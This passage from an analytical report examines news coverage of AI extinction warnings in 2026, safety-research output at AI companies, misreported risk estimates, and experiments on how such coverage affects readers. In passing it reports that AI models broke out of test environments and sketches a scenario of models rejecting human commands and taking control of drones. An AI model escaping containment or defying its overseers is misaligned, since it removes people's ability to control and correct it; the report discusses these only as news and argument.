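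On this measure, safety and reliability made up 16 percent of the companies' papers and 12 percent of the universities'. That does not fit the simple view that companies care only about products, although university researchers have less reason to work on the safety of products they do not sell.

The companies' safety papers focused on alignment and testing models before release. Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for terms related to problems that arise in use, such as medical advice, misinformation, persuasion and hallucination. Only 4 percent of the companies' papers matched, compared with 6 percent of the universities'. The companies had about six papers on behavioural risks such as flattery and persuasion, and neither group had any on addiction or people forming relationships with chatbots. Academics had come to do almost all the research on bias.

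These percentages are rough. A keyword search misses papers that describe the same problem in other words, and it includes papers that are not about safety. Only 26 percent of the medical papers were about safety. The researchers also did not collect papers from Meta's website, so Meta's output is probably larger than it appears.

Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial incentives and a philosophy that prioritises existential risk. They think companies already concentrate too much on alignment and too little on what chatbots do to their users, whereas Leike wanted OpenAI to give alignment more computing power. A journalist could quote both in a story about companies neglecting safety, and readers would not realise that they disagree about which research to fund.

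The institute's index includes a more recent count, which covers only research that might help prevent extreme risks. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs a site that monitors AI companies, compiled the list up to July 2025, and the institute's staff extended it to the end of May 2026.

| Period | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | Alibaba Cloud | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 7 | 2 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 22 |
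| 2024 | 11 | 12 | 11 | 5 | 1 | 40 |
| 2025 | 20 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 2 | 41 |
| January to May 2026 | 8 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 24 |

The other four companies had no papers on the list. At the rate of early 2026, the year's total would be about 58 (24 × 12 ÷ 5), so the published research has not shrunk. OpenAI published six times as many of these papers in 2024, the year Leike resigned, as in 2023. Some of that work must have begun while his team still existed, and the total fell to nine in 2025.

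More papers do not necessarily mean a narrower gap. The number of papers is also a poor measure of effort, because a paper that took a week counts the same as one that took a year. Companies do not publish everything, either. Strauss and colleagues saw signs that published AI research declined between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, which may be holding papers back for competitive reasons.

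### Staff, money and computing power

The institute asked each company how many full-time technical staff worked mainly on safety research. Of the five that answered the survey, only Z.ai gave a number, "10+", and its team works on immediate product safety, such as blocking attempts to bypass a chatbot's safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic named their teams or research areas but didn't say how many people worked in them. Reporters who write that a company's safety staff is too small usually have to rely on former members of that staff.

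More is known about the money companies give to outside researchers. In February 2026, OpenAI committed $7.5 million to an alignment research fund created by Britain's AI Security Institute. A Google DeepMind fund distributes $5 million to $15 million a year. Anthropic usually offers outside safety researchers $1,000 in credits for using its models, and it also pays for a four-month fellowship. The institute found no such grant programme at the other six companies. These sums don't show what a company spends on its own safety research, which could be hundreds of times larger or falling.

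The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has committed $25 billion to curing diseases and to what it calls "AI resilience", which includes safety research, independent testing and industry standards. The foundation promised to invest at least $1 billion of the total within a year of March 2026. In its survey answer, OpenAI did not divide either sum between the two causes, so a headline about $25 billion for AI safety would be wrong.

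The only public figure for computing power, the subject of Leike's most specific complaint, is the 20 percent that OpenAI promised. The index has no indicator for computing power, and the survey's questions on safety teams cover only staff.

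## The extinction warnings of September 2026

Jan Leike's 2024 complaint about "shiny products" drew 6.1 million views on X. In September 2026, a post by another departing researcher, Jacob Coxon of Anthropic, drew more than 100 million in about a day. In earlier counts, only a few percent of AI articles mentioned human extinction, but now the subject opened national news programmes, and within a week President Trump had called the danger a hoax. Reporters accurately conveyed that some of the people who build AI are frightened of it. They were less reliable about who had estimated the risk at more than 10 percent and what such an estimate means.

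### From a resignation to a presidential reply

*The Wall Street Journal* broke the story shortly before 8 p.m. Eastern time on Tuesday, September 8, in an article that the Greek newspaper *To Vima* republished. The article reported that Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher who specialised in training new models, was leaving the industry because he feared that AI systems able to improve themselves could spiral out of control. He said many colleagues now used words like "crunchtime" and "endgame".

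Coxon posted his own statement on X within 20 minutes, according to the conservative news site The Daily Wire. He wrote that Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any human. He added that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

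Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied on X that Coxon was correct. Newport quotes the reply at length in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". He later added that the risk from present models was low, but that he was worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop ever better AI systems. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that senior employees were generally more concerned than junior ones.

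By Wednesday evening, Coxon had appeared on Fox News and CNN. On the BBC's *Newsnight*, Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, called Hubinger's estimate "not unreasonable". The presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, answered, "Wow. Oh my god." In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball cites this exchange as an example of how unprepared journalists were to question such claims.

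Over the weekend of September 12–13, the heads of some of the largest AI companies called for slower development, as The New Daily's *Trump* (2026) reported. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted an industry-wide slowdown, outside audits and international safeguards, according to TechSpot's *Trump calls AI safety concerns a "hoax"* (2026). On Monday, September 14, Savannah Guthrie opened NBC's *Today* with the words "Doomsday warning!"

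Trump replied the same day in a series of posts on Truth Social. "I am the Hoax Buster," he wrote in one, which also ridiculed the idea of robots marching into cities. RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026), an AFP story, reported that he compared the fears to warnings about climate change. He wrote that the only safeguard AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that the government already had "tremendous" power over the companies. Stan (2026) reported in *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* that he also asked why the heads of AI companies would ever want regulation.

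Coxon's post was nearly a complete frame in Entman's sense. It had a problem (uncontrollable AI), a cause (the race between companies), a moral judgement (the companies were gambling with people's lives) and a tentative remedy, "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". Trump offered a rival frame in which the problem was a "sick conspiracy" and he was the remedy. His reply also gave reporters a simpler story, a quarrel between the president and the AI companies, which they could cover without asking whether the warnings were right. Basu (2026) wrote in *I am the Hoax Buster* that Trump had recast the debate "in starkly personal terms".

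### Who said 10 percent

The estimate was Hubinger's, as Nathan Lambert pointed out in the newsletter Interconnects, but two television anchors misattributed it. In PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026), Geoff Bennett attributed it to Coxon, a minute or two after his guest, Amrith Ramkumar of *The Wall Street Journal*, had correctly attributed it to one of Anthropic's top scientists. On ABC, David Muir attributed it to "a former AI researcher", in a broadcast quoted by Fox News' *Networks embrace their latest form of panic* (2026). In print, Forlini (2026) attributed it correctly in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*.

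| Speaker or writer | Whose estimate | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, on X | His own ("I personally") | More than 10% |
| Ramkumar, on PBS News Hour | A top Anthropic scientist's, worded as "we" | More than 10% |
| Bennett, on PBS News Hour | Coxon's | Roughly 10% |
| Muir, on ABC, quoted by Fox News | A former AI researcher's | More than 10% |
| Forlini | Anthropic's head of alignment's | More than 10% |

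Muir could have meant someone else, but his wording about AI killing all humans within a decade closely matches the post by Hubinger, who had not left Anthropic.

Misattributing Hubinger's number to Coxon makes it seem more independent and less expert than it was. Ramkumar told viewers that Coxon "no longer has skin in the game", which made his warning more credible, but Hubinger still worked at Anthropic. Hubinger was also in charge of the research meant to prevent the disaster, while Coxon trained models and had been at the company for four months.

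Ramkumar made a different error by changing Hubinger's "I" to "we". Hubinger had used "we" for the belief that AI could kill everyone and "I" for the estimate. Viewers could easily have concluded that Anthropic's scientists had agreed on a figure. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* avoided this by describing the number as a personal estimate and not a company forecast.

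Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) also combined the researchers' different timeframes. It began by reporting that three Anthropic researchers had warned that AI could destroy humans "this decade". Coxon had written about the end of the decade, but Hubinger's estimate extended to 2036, and Marks had written only that extinction could happen in the next few years.

### What a p(doom) means

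The term p(doom) means a person's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe. It began as insiders' shorthand, and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* explained it to a wider audience, listing estimates from Hinton (10 to 20 percent), Elon Musk (up to 20 percent), and Amodei (25 percent).

These figures estimate different things. Amodei gave the chance that things go "really, really badly", which could happen without human extinction. Axios presented Hinton's range as the chance of human extinction, while *Fortune* presented it as the chance of an AI-driven catastrophe. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined OpenAI's board that week, wrote that if people permanently lost control of superintelligence, "most people could die". That falls short of extinction, so a reporter should not list him among those predicting it.

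A p(doom) such as Hubinger's describes how confident a person is, much like the odds someone might give on an election. Readers can also easily mistake it for a measured rate, such as an engineer's figure that a valve fails once in 10,000 uses. The engineer's figure comes from counting failures, but nobody can count how many civilisations built superintelligence and died out. One can check a forecaster who makes many estimates of confidence, because about one in ten of the events rated at 10 percent should happen. An estimate of human extinction cannot be checked this way, because nobody would be left to record a correct prediction.

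Axios asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft would end in catastrophe. The comparison explains why people were shocked that Anthropic was continuing. But Boeing's figure would come from test flights and records of earlier aircraft, so the comparison also makes Hubinger's figure sound better supported than it is.

Treating the estimate as a rate can even reverse what he meant. If a 10 percent risk were spread evenly over ten years, the risk in each year would be:

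1 − 0.9^(1/10) ≈ 0.0105

That is about a 1 in 95 chance of everyone dying in the coming year. But Hubinger had said that the risk from present models was low. He expected most of the danger to come later, if AI began to improve itself quickly.

A reporter could learn more by asking how someone arrived at the number. One way is to multiply three probabilities: that superintelligence arrives within the decade, that people then lose control of it, and that everyone dies as a result. With invented values of 60, 50 and 40 percent, the result is 12 percent (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4). Someone who accepts the last two values but gives superintelligence a 5 percent chance of arriving within the decade gets 1 percent (0.05 × 0.5 × 0.4).

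Much of the September argument was about the first of these probabilities. Lambert thinks the chance of extinction is too low to be worth discussing because AI will not improve itself as fast as the companies' researchers expect. People still have to allocate computing power and manage projects, and models that excel at mathematics remain weak at other kinds of reasoning. He does take AI-caused disasters, such as attacks on critical infrastructure, seriously. Viewers who heard only "10 percent" could not tell that the disagreement was largely about the first probability.

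### The same facts in different outlets

Tone varied greatly even among journalists working from the same few posts. Axios called the concerns "chilling" on the first morning, then investigated Coxon's shares, and later in the week published an explainer on the numbers. In it, Axios observed that people outside the companies were hearing a safety alarm when researchers meant a thought experiment.

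The Associated Press's coverage was much calmer. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026), which PBS published, did not mention Hubinger's estimate. It also softened Coxon's claim about "the people building AI" to "some" of them, which was probably more accurate. But Huamani wrote that both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had broken out of test environments that summer, although Anthropic's had used an internet connection left open by mistake.

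Journalists on public radio and television spent more time on how AI could cause extinction. In an NPR interview published by KTTZ (2026), the host said Coxon's claim made it hard to know how seriously to take the warning, then asked how such a thing could happen. Bennett told PBS viewers that nobody was describing a chatbot out to kill everyone. Ramkumar outlined a scenario in which models train themselves, learn to reject human commands and gain control of drones or robots, but he stressed that the researchers considered this possible but not necessarily likely. Neither man mentioned Hubinger's admission that Anthropic lacked a plan during the seven-minute interview. Viewers would have learned more about the state of safety research from that admission than from the percentage.

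*Fortune* reported the resignation in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026), but dated the post to Monday instead of Tuesday. A day later, the magazine ran an analysis of why so many people had noticed Coxon and a commentary in which Forlini complained that he had offered no proof.

Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun* mocked the affair, recommending that someone read Coxon's words aloud by a campfire with a flashlight under their chin. The article was still fairly accurate. It explained that Coxon's main concern was competition between companies and that he was not revealing any secrets.

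Fox News broadcast the alarm and also criticised it. Its programme *Special Report* promoted an interview with Coxon with the words "ULTIMATE SUPER WEAPON". Ten days later, the Fox column that quoted Muir accused the broadcast networks of wanting to scare viewers with "forecasts, not facts". That complaint was reasonable about Guthrie's opening words, but it also applies to Fox's own promotion.

Journalists also disagreed about what to call Coxon. The New Daily described him as a safety researcher, though he had worked on training models. Axios called him a whistleblower in a headline, a word usually reserved for people who expose hidden wrongdoing. Ball called him a junior researcher. Readers' trust in the warning could depend on which description they saw.

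Nobody seems to have published a count of how many newspaper articles or broadcasts covered the warnings, or how many included a sceptic. The Fox column relied on a few striking examples, as critics of the coverage generally did. A researcher could do a proper count using television transcripts, recording whether each report named Hubinger, described the number as a personal estimate, and gave any reason to believe or doubt it.

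### Why this warning spread

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compared the reach of Coxon's post with that of earlier warnings. Mrinank Sharma, who resigned from Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, got about 1 million views in 48 hours. Coxon's post had been up for less than 48 hours when Forlini's article appeared on Thursday afternoon, and it had already passed 150 million views. No time period is given for Leike's 6.1 million.

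One user can see the same post several times, so a post's view count can exceed the number of people who saw it. PBS correctly reported that the post "has now been seen more than 70 million times". The Associated Press reported views as people, writing that Coxon's posts had reached more than 100 million people overnight, and Fortune (2026) republished the sentence. Views also do not measure agreement. The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge recorded 700,000 likes at 140 million views, or one like for every 200 views. All these figures come from a single platform and would be the same if no newspaper had covered the story.

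The messages also differed. Leike complained about OpenAI's priorities, though Lichtenberg calls his post "nearly identical" to Coxon's. Sharma's letter was harder to follow. According to Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the 'world is in peril'*, it was "cryptic" and blamed a series of connected crises, not just AI. Coxon's plain statement about everyone dying unsurprisingly travelled further.

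Confirmation from colleagues probably helped Coxon's warning draw attention. Ramkumar pointed out that others at Anthropic could have distanced themselves from Coxon, but a senior scientist agreed with him instead. Axios wrote that Hubinger's reply had made the warning "vastly more explosive". But confirmation cannot be enough by itself. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and founders of Anthropic, signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The signatories outnumbered Coxon's backers and were more senior, but the letter caused no comparable public reaction. Lichtenberg gives no view count for it.

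Lichtenberg also suggests that anger about data centres had prepared the public for the warnings. Polls showed opinion turning against data centres in February and March 2026. By September, 64 percent of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos survey thought building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77 percent were worried about electricity prices. Hinton had left Google in 2023, before data centres were a political issue. This explanation fits the order of events, but so would anything else that grew between 2023 and 2026. People can worry about their electricity bills without believing that AI will kill everyone, and the surveys did not measure whether one worry led to the other.

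Coxon himself told *Wired* that the timing mattered because the summer's test incidents had made people more receptive. Lambert agreed, comparing earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground that had since dried out. This explanation is more convincing than the data-centre theory because the incidents were directly relevant to whether companies could control their models. But the July letter also followed OpenAI's incident, and it did not have the same effect.

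Chance and imitation could account for some of what remains. In an information cascade, people reasonably copy others and stop relying on their own judgement. Suppose each reader has a weak hunch about whether a warning is true, and the first two endorse it. A third reader who has doubts counts two hunches in favour and one against, so endorses it too. Because the third would have endorsed it either way, the fourth reader learns nothing from that endorsement and makes the same decision. Later readers do the same, so a million endorsements can contain no more evidence than the first two.

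Lichtenberg points out that a cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one. Hubinger and Marks knew what they and their colleagues believed, so they were not simply copying Coxon. The singer Sheryl Crow, who urged her Instagram followers to take Coxon seriously, presumably had no such knowledge, so her support could widen the audience without adding evidence.

Coxon organised some of the early attention by arranging the *Journal* exclusive before he posted. Lambert suspects that he also told campaigners in advance and asked them to share the post. Lambert calls this "opportunistic media coordination" and considers it normal. The Daily Wire reported that officers of three AI policy organisations had shared the post within 15 minutes, and that all three organisations or their affiliates had received money from Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic. It concluded that the whole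 affair was an "op". Bret Baier of Fox News asked Coxon whether he had coordinated with anyone outside, and Coxon said no.

The post was shared so quickly that some campaigners may have known about it in advance, but that is not evidence that Anthropic planned it. Campaigners would also have had good reason to promote Sharma's and Leike's resignations, so their help does not explain why news of Coxon's spread so much further.

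Politicians reacted unusually fast. Lichtenberg describes the response as bipartisan, and Republican Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". But by one count cited by The Daily Wire, only three of the 22 governors and members of Congress who called for regulation in response were Republicans. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence.

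### Whether the warnings were marketing

Even before Coxon's post, critics said that frightening predictions help sell AI. In June 2026, Cal Newport, a computer science professor, accused the industry of "doom trolling" in Amanpour and Company's interview *Doom Trolling* (2026). The timing of the September warnings looked particularly suspicious because Anthropic was weeks away from a stock offering that could value it at $2 trillion. Mark O'Connell (2026) argued in *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us* that apocalyptic ideas serve the industry's "abysmal hunger for investment capital". David Sacks and others accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, meaning that it wants rules that would hold back its competitors.

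This is a weak explanation of Coxon's conduct. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested, or become his to keep. Employees had to stay for six months, and he had stayed for four. Forlini's statement that he "gave up his shares" is slightly inaccurate because he never fully owned them, but he did give up the prospect of a great deal of money. He still had shares in OpenAI and could benefit if fear raises the value of every leading AI company, but he had publicly accused OpenAI of gambling with people's lives and suggested a temporary ban on better models.

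Hubinger's case is less clear, since he remained an employee. Still, saying that a company could kill everyone and has no plan to prevent it is a strange way to promote its stock offering. Axios noted that people had interpreted his post as either a blunder or calculated marketing, and responded that influential figures in AI had held the same position for years. If Hubinger and others held these views long before the offering, it cannot be the reason they hold them, though it could affect when a company wants them to speak.

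The Daily Wire thought the employees' agreement with Coxon made regulatory capture more plausible. But sincere employees would also be expected to agree with him, so their agreement does little to distinguish the two explanations. By September, Newport himself thought the companies were acting "outside market interest," driven by a quasi-religious belief in superintelligence. This view is almost the opposite of the marketing theory, though he was just as angry.

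Even a sincere warning can help a company by making its technology sound powerful. Reporters can cover that effect without accusing Coxon of lying. They can ask who gains from the warnings and whether the proposed rules would burden Anthropic more than its rivals.

### What evidence the warnings contained

Critics on several sides complained that journalists had passed on the claims without demanding evidence. Ball wrote that there had been "remarkably" little questioning of where the claims came from. Ball (2026) went further in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, arguing that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators. Taylor Lorenz, a technology journalist, accused Coxon of "vagueposting and fomenting fear". Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said Coxon had revealed no private information about either company.

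This complaint is stronger against some of Coxon's claims than others. He claimed that people who build AI believe it could kill everyone. Hubinger and Marks confirmed this under their own names, and Joe Benton, another Anthropic safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Lambert was unsure whether most employees agreed, but thought a substantial group did. This is good evidence for a news story about what insiders believe.

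It is much weaker evidence that they are right. Coxon's colleagues work together and read the same arguments, so their judgements are not independent. Lambert thinks the atmosphere inside the companies distorts employees' forecasts, though he acknowledges that many of them predicted AI's progress better than he did. Ball's rule that insiders are less reliable would be too broad. Insiders know more than outsiders about what unreleased models can do, but that doesn't make them experts on how a civilisation might end.

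Coxon also claimed that the companies were acting irresponsibly, and the critics were right to ask for details. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of its competitors. He feared that a company under pressure to race would in future have to "cut corners" or skip steps in overseeing its models. The Next Web explained that he considered the safety work real but not enough to withstand that pressure. His resignation is therefore not evidence that Anthropic had shortened a test or released a model too early, though readers who saw only "gambling with our lives" could easily have assumed that it was.

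Forlini wanted "receipts" such as emails and screenshots, and complained that Coxon had proposed no solution. Her request makes sense for the charge of irresponsibility but not for a prediction, which has to be supported with reasons. Her complaint is overstated. Coxon had mentioned a temporary ban in his post and, on Fox News the day before her article appeared, had called for international cooperation. He was vague about how either would work.

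Some critics were also careless with the facts. Bode (2026), in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, accused the press of telling people that software had gained human-level awareness and was about to kill everyone. Coxon had warned about future systems, and his argument did not require them to be conscious. Bode's criticism was stronger when he pointed out that Coxon had worked at Anthropic only briefly. *The Wall Street Journal* did not mention this until the tenth paragraph of its article, according to The Daily Wire.

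Unlike most of the other critics, Newport examined the technology itself. He argued that the real danger came from a narrow type of system, an AI agent with hacking tools and few safeguards that runs for days without supervision. He wrote that companies could stop building such agents and lose almost no expected revenue. Newport guessed that Hubinger was referring to these agents, but Hubinger had said he was worried about superintelligence that did not yet exist. Banning the agents Newport described might prevent another hacking incident without settling the disagreement about extinction.

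### The story by December

The criticism outlasted the surge of attention. On September 22, Linehan wrote in *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?* (2026) that media coverage had left people "uncomfortably short on answers". Two days later, Bode said that nothing had changed and that nobody was slowing down or adding meaningful safeguards. That was premature, because in November Anthropic postponed training its next model and OpenAI let in its first embedded assessors. However, there is no public evidence that Coxon's post caused either decision.

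By early December, the columnist Jennifer O'Connell (2026) was treating AI warnings as a weekly routine. In *AI warnings sound like a drunk on a street corner*, she complained that the people issuing them never seemed able to name a project or company to shut down, or a person to punish. Forlini had made almost the same complaint about Coxon three months earlier.

In the caption on O'Connell's column, the latest "doomsday klaxon" was a call by technology companies to urgently adopt post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. After months of talk about extinction, a computer security warning with a specific remedy had ended up in the same category as a prediction that everyone would die.

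## What coverage does to readers

News about the risk of human extinction from AI makes readers somewhat more worried about extinction, but the main experiments found no consistent drop in their concern about harm AI is already doing. This is evidence against the simplest form of a common complaint, that such coverage distracts readers from present harms. Much less is known about the effect of weeks of heavy coverage, such as that of September 2026, and polls from around that time are mixed.

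### The distraction argument

In 2023, the journal *Nature* published an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to critics of this kind, quotes its verdict that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". The same year, Hanna and Bender urged readers of Scientific American to focus on real harm "over the end-of-humanity hype". Applied to the news, the argument has three steps:

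1. People can pay attention to only so many problems.
2. Stories about extinction use up some of that attention.
3. People therefore become less concerned about present harms, such as biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs.

The first step is hard to deny. The second is less certain, because a frightening story may make readers more interested in AI as a whole, and they may take that extra attention away from an unrelated subject such as taxes. The third could be false even if the second is true, because people can stay worried about a subject after they stop reading about it.

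"Attention" can mean a reader's concern, space in a newspaper, a legislator's time or a foundation's money. Stories about AI causing human extinction could take up one of these without affecting the others.

### Five headlines about extinction

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments on how coverage affects readers' concern. The experiments ran between February and June 2024, with 9,300 people in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. The researchers preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses before they collected the data.

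One group of participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with its opening text. Another group read five about present harms, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read none. To keep the style the same, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of *The New York Times*. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

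The table gives the effects of the extinction headlines, in points on the rating scale.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
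| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P value is the probability of a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, so about three would have fallen below 0.05 by chance if the headlines had no effect (69 × 0.05 = 3.45). The adjusted P values correct for this.

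The headlines did make extinction seem more plausible. Ratings rose by 0.28 on a five-point scale, equivalent to slightly more than a quarter of readers moving up one point. In the first experiment, people who had read about extinction also thought AI more capable of causing present harms, the opposite of what one would expect if the headlines had distracted them from those harms. That effect was weaker in the third experiment and could have been chance there.

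The fall of 0.42 in the second experiment is the best evidence for the distraction argument, and its adjusted P value is only just above the usual threshold for significance. But the third experiment, which had more participants and asked them to rate every statement instead of one picked at random, found a small rise. The published figures for that experiment imply a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly −0.18 to +0.40, so a fall of more than about a fifth of a point on the ten-point scale is unlikely.

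Participants in every group thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones. The University of Zurich's press release about the research, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, made this its headline. The result is not very surprising, because several of the present harms are already happening. Participants rated the impact of the two kinds of harm about equally.

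Hoes and Gilardi's results count against the claim that readers who have just seen extinction headlines care less about bias or job losses. However, participants did not have to choose between dangers when rating them. Someone can rate every danger nine out of ten and still have time to write to a politician about only one.

### Editors' space and lawmakers' time

A newspaper's space is more clearly limited than a reader's concern. Suppose a newspaper prints 20 articles about AI a week and its editors want five more about extinction. If the total stays at 20, they have to drop five others, though these could be product stories rather than reports of present harms. If the total rises to 25, they can keep all the existing AI coverage but may print less about something else. An experiment with headlines cannot show which happens, because the researchers decide what everyone reads.

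Before September 2026, articles about extinction were probably too few to displace much coverage of other AI harms. Allaham and colleagues counted about 1,180 articles on existential risk across 27 countries, and about 15,100 others that reported harm. Even if every article on existential risk had replaced one about a present harm, the replaced articles would have added only about 8 percent to the 15,100. This is weak evidence about a week when extinction led the national news.

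Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) assess a version of the argument about institutions in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. In this version, talk of extinction has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment.
- It lets technology executives dominate debates about policy while they argue for regulating themselves.
- It allows companies to turn public discussion towards the future.
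- It leads politicians to write laws for AI that does not exist yet.

These effects are then supposed to distract from present harms.

Swoboda and colleagues found little support for any of this. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT's success explains that more simply. Executives have long dominated policy debates in other industries, such as tobacco and energy, where they usually played down the risks. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that current problems deserved full attention, so companies can use the distraction argument themselves.

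Their evidence about lawmakers comes largely from California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on present problems such as deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. The veto is weaker evidence now because the state has since adopted SB 53, which regulates frontier developers. But the deepfake laws show that one legislature can deal with both subjects.

Swoboda and colleagues concede that some trade-offs are real. For example, cleaning biased material out of training data may do nothing to prevent an AI system from escaping control. One member of the group, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against catastrophic risk, so the group is not neutral. Their reasoning is easy to check, but a few examples of legislation cannot show how lawmakers would have spent their time if nobody had mentioned extinction.

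*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a September 2026 review, accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's results weigh against the idea that individuals are simply distracted, but it lists funding, expertise and regulators' attention among the matters those results leave unresolved. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

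### Noticing a slanted story

Readers can find an article frightening without changing their minds much about its subject. In *Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Brauner, Glawe and Ziefle (2026) gave 1,151 people in Germany a short mock newspaper article about robots that work beside people in factories. Each article was either favourable or unfavourable and dealt with workers' safety, jobs or autonomy. Participants judged the article first, then such robots in general.

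Readers clearly noticed the difference in framing, which affected their judgements of the articles more than their judgements of the robots. Pillai's trace, a measure of the effect that here runs from 0 (no effect) to 1 (complete separation between the groups), was 0.383 for the articles and 0.050 for the robots. The groups differed most in how negative and how frightening they found the articles.

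Framing shifted opinions of the robots slightly, but far less than it shifted reactions to the article itself. On a scale from 0 to 100, readers of the favourable articles rated the robots' overall value at 60.0 on average, compared with 56.8 among readers of the unfavourable ones, a gap of about a sixth of a standard deviation. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 56 percent of people who read a favourable article valued the robots more than the average reader of an unfavourable one did, compared with the 50 percent expected if framing made no difference.

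The result for risk is less clear. Brauner and colleagues write that unfavourable articles made the robots seem riskier, but their reported averages show the opposite, which suggests that the scale was reversed or the labels were swapped.

The articles also differed in their factual claims, not just their emphasis. In one pair, one article predicted that serious injuries would fall by 30 percent and the other predicted that they would rise by 30 percent. Even these opposite predictions shifted readers' opinions only slightly. Readers may not have believed what they read, or may have already made up their minds. A critic who judges AI coverage by how alarming it sounds could therefore easily overestimate its effect on readers. However, factory robots are more familiar than superintelligence, and people may hold firmer opinions about them.

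### Ten months of ChatGPT news in the Netherlands

Critics who accuse journalists of spreading panic usually mean something stronger than worry. In sociology, a moral panic is a short period of intense, mostly hostile debate about a supposed threat. Concern rises suddenly, people grow hostile towards whatever they blame, and many agree on an exaggerated view of the danger. Past examples include fears about crime and the social network Myspace. Researchers have usually assumed that the news drives these panics but have seldom checked.

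For *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?*, Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025) collected 2,056 articles that mentioned ChatGPT, published by 11 Dutch news outlets from January to October 2023. Over the same months, they repeatedly surveyed a panel of Dutch adults. Their analysis included 1,212 people at the beginning of the year and 750 in the autumn.

The researchers found no clear sign of a panic. The share of people who had heard of ChatGPT rose from 56 to 88 percent, but the tone of the articles stayed about the same, and the proportion of negative sentences fell. On a seven-point scale from making society worse to making it better, people who knew of ChatGPT gave it an average of 3.58 at the start and 3.59 at the end, both slightly more pessimistic than the midpoint of 4.

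To find out whether the news had influenced these opinions, Dubèl and colleagues used linking, which combines a survey with an analysis of news content. Each person said how many days a week they used each outlet. Software rated the tone of every sentence about ChatGPT, and the researchers gave each article a score from −1 (all negative) to 1 (all positive). They then calculated each person's exposure by adding up, for all the outlets:

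days of use per week × number of ChatGPT articles × average tone

A hypothetical reader uses one newspaper five days a week and another two days a week. In the past month, the first printed 20 articles about ChatGPT with an average tone of −0.2, and the second printed 10 with an average tone of 0.1. The reader's score is (5 × 20 × −0.2) + (2 × 10 × 0.1) = −18. If news changes people's opinions, those with very negative scores should become more pessimistic than those with positive scores. The researchers controlled for earlier opinions because pessimists may choose gloomier newspapers.

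News exposure helped people learn that ChatGPT existed. Among people who had not heard of it, the statistical model predicts that 54 percent of those with high exposure would learn of it by the next survey, compared with 45 percent of those with low exposure. But neither the tone of the news nor the strength of its language had a detectable effect on what people thought ChatGPT would do to society. This resembles the old distinction between influencing which topics people think about and influencing their opinions on those topics.

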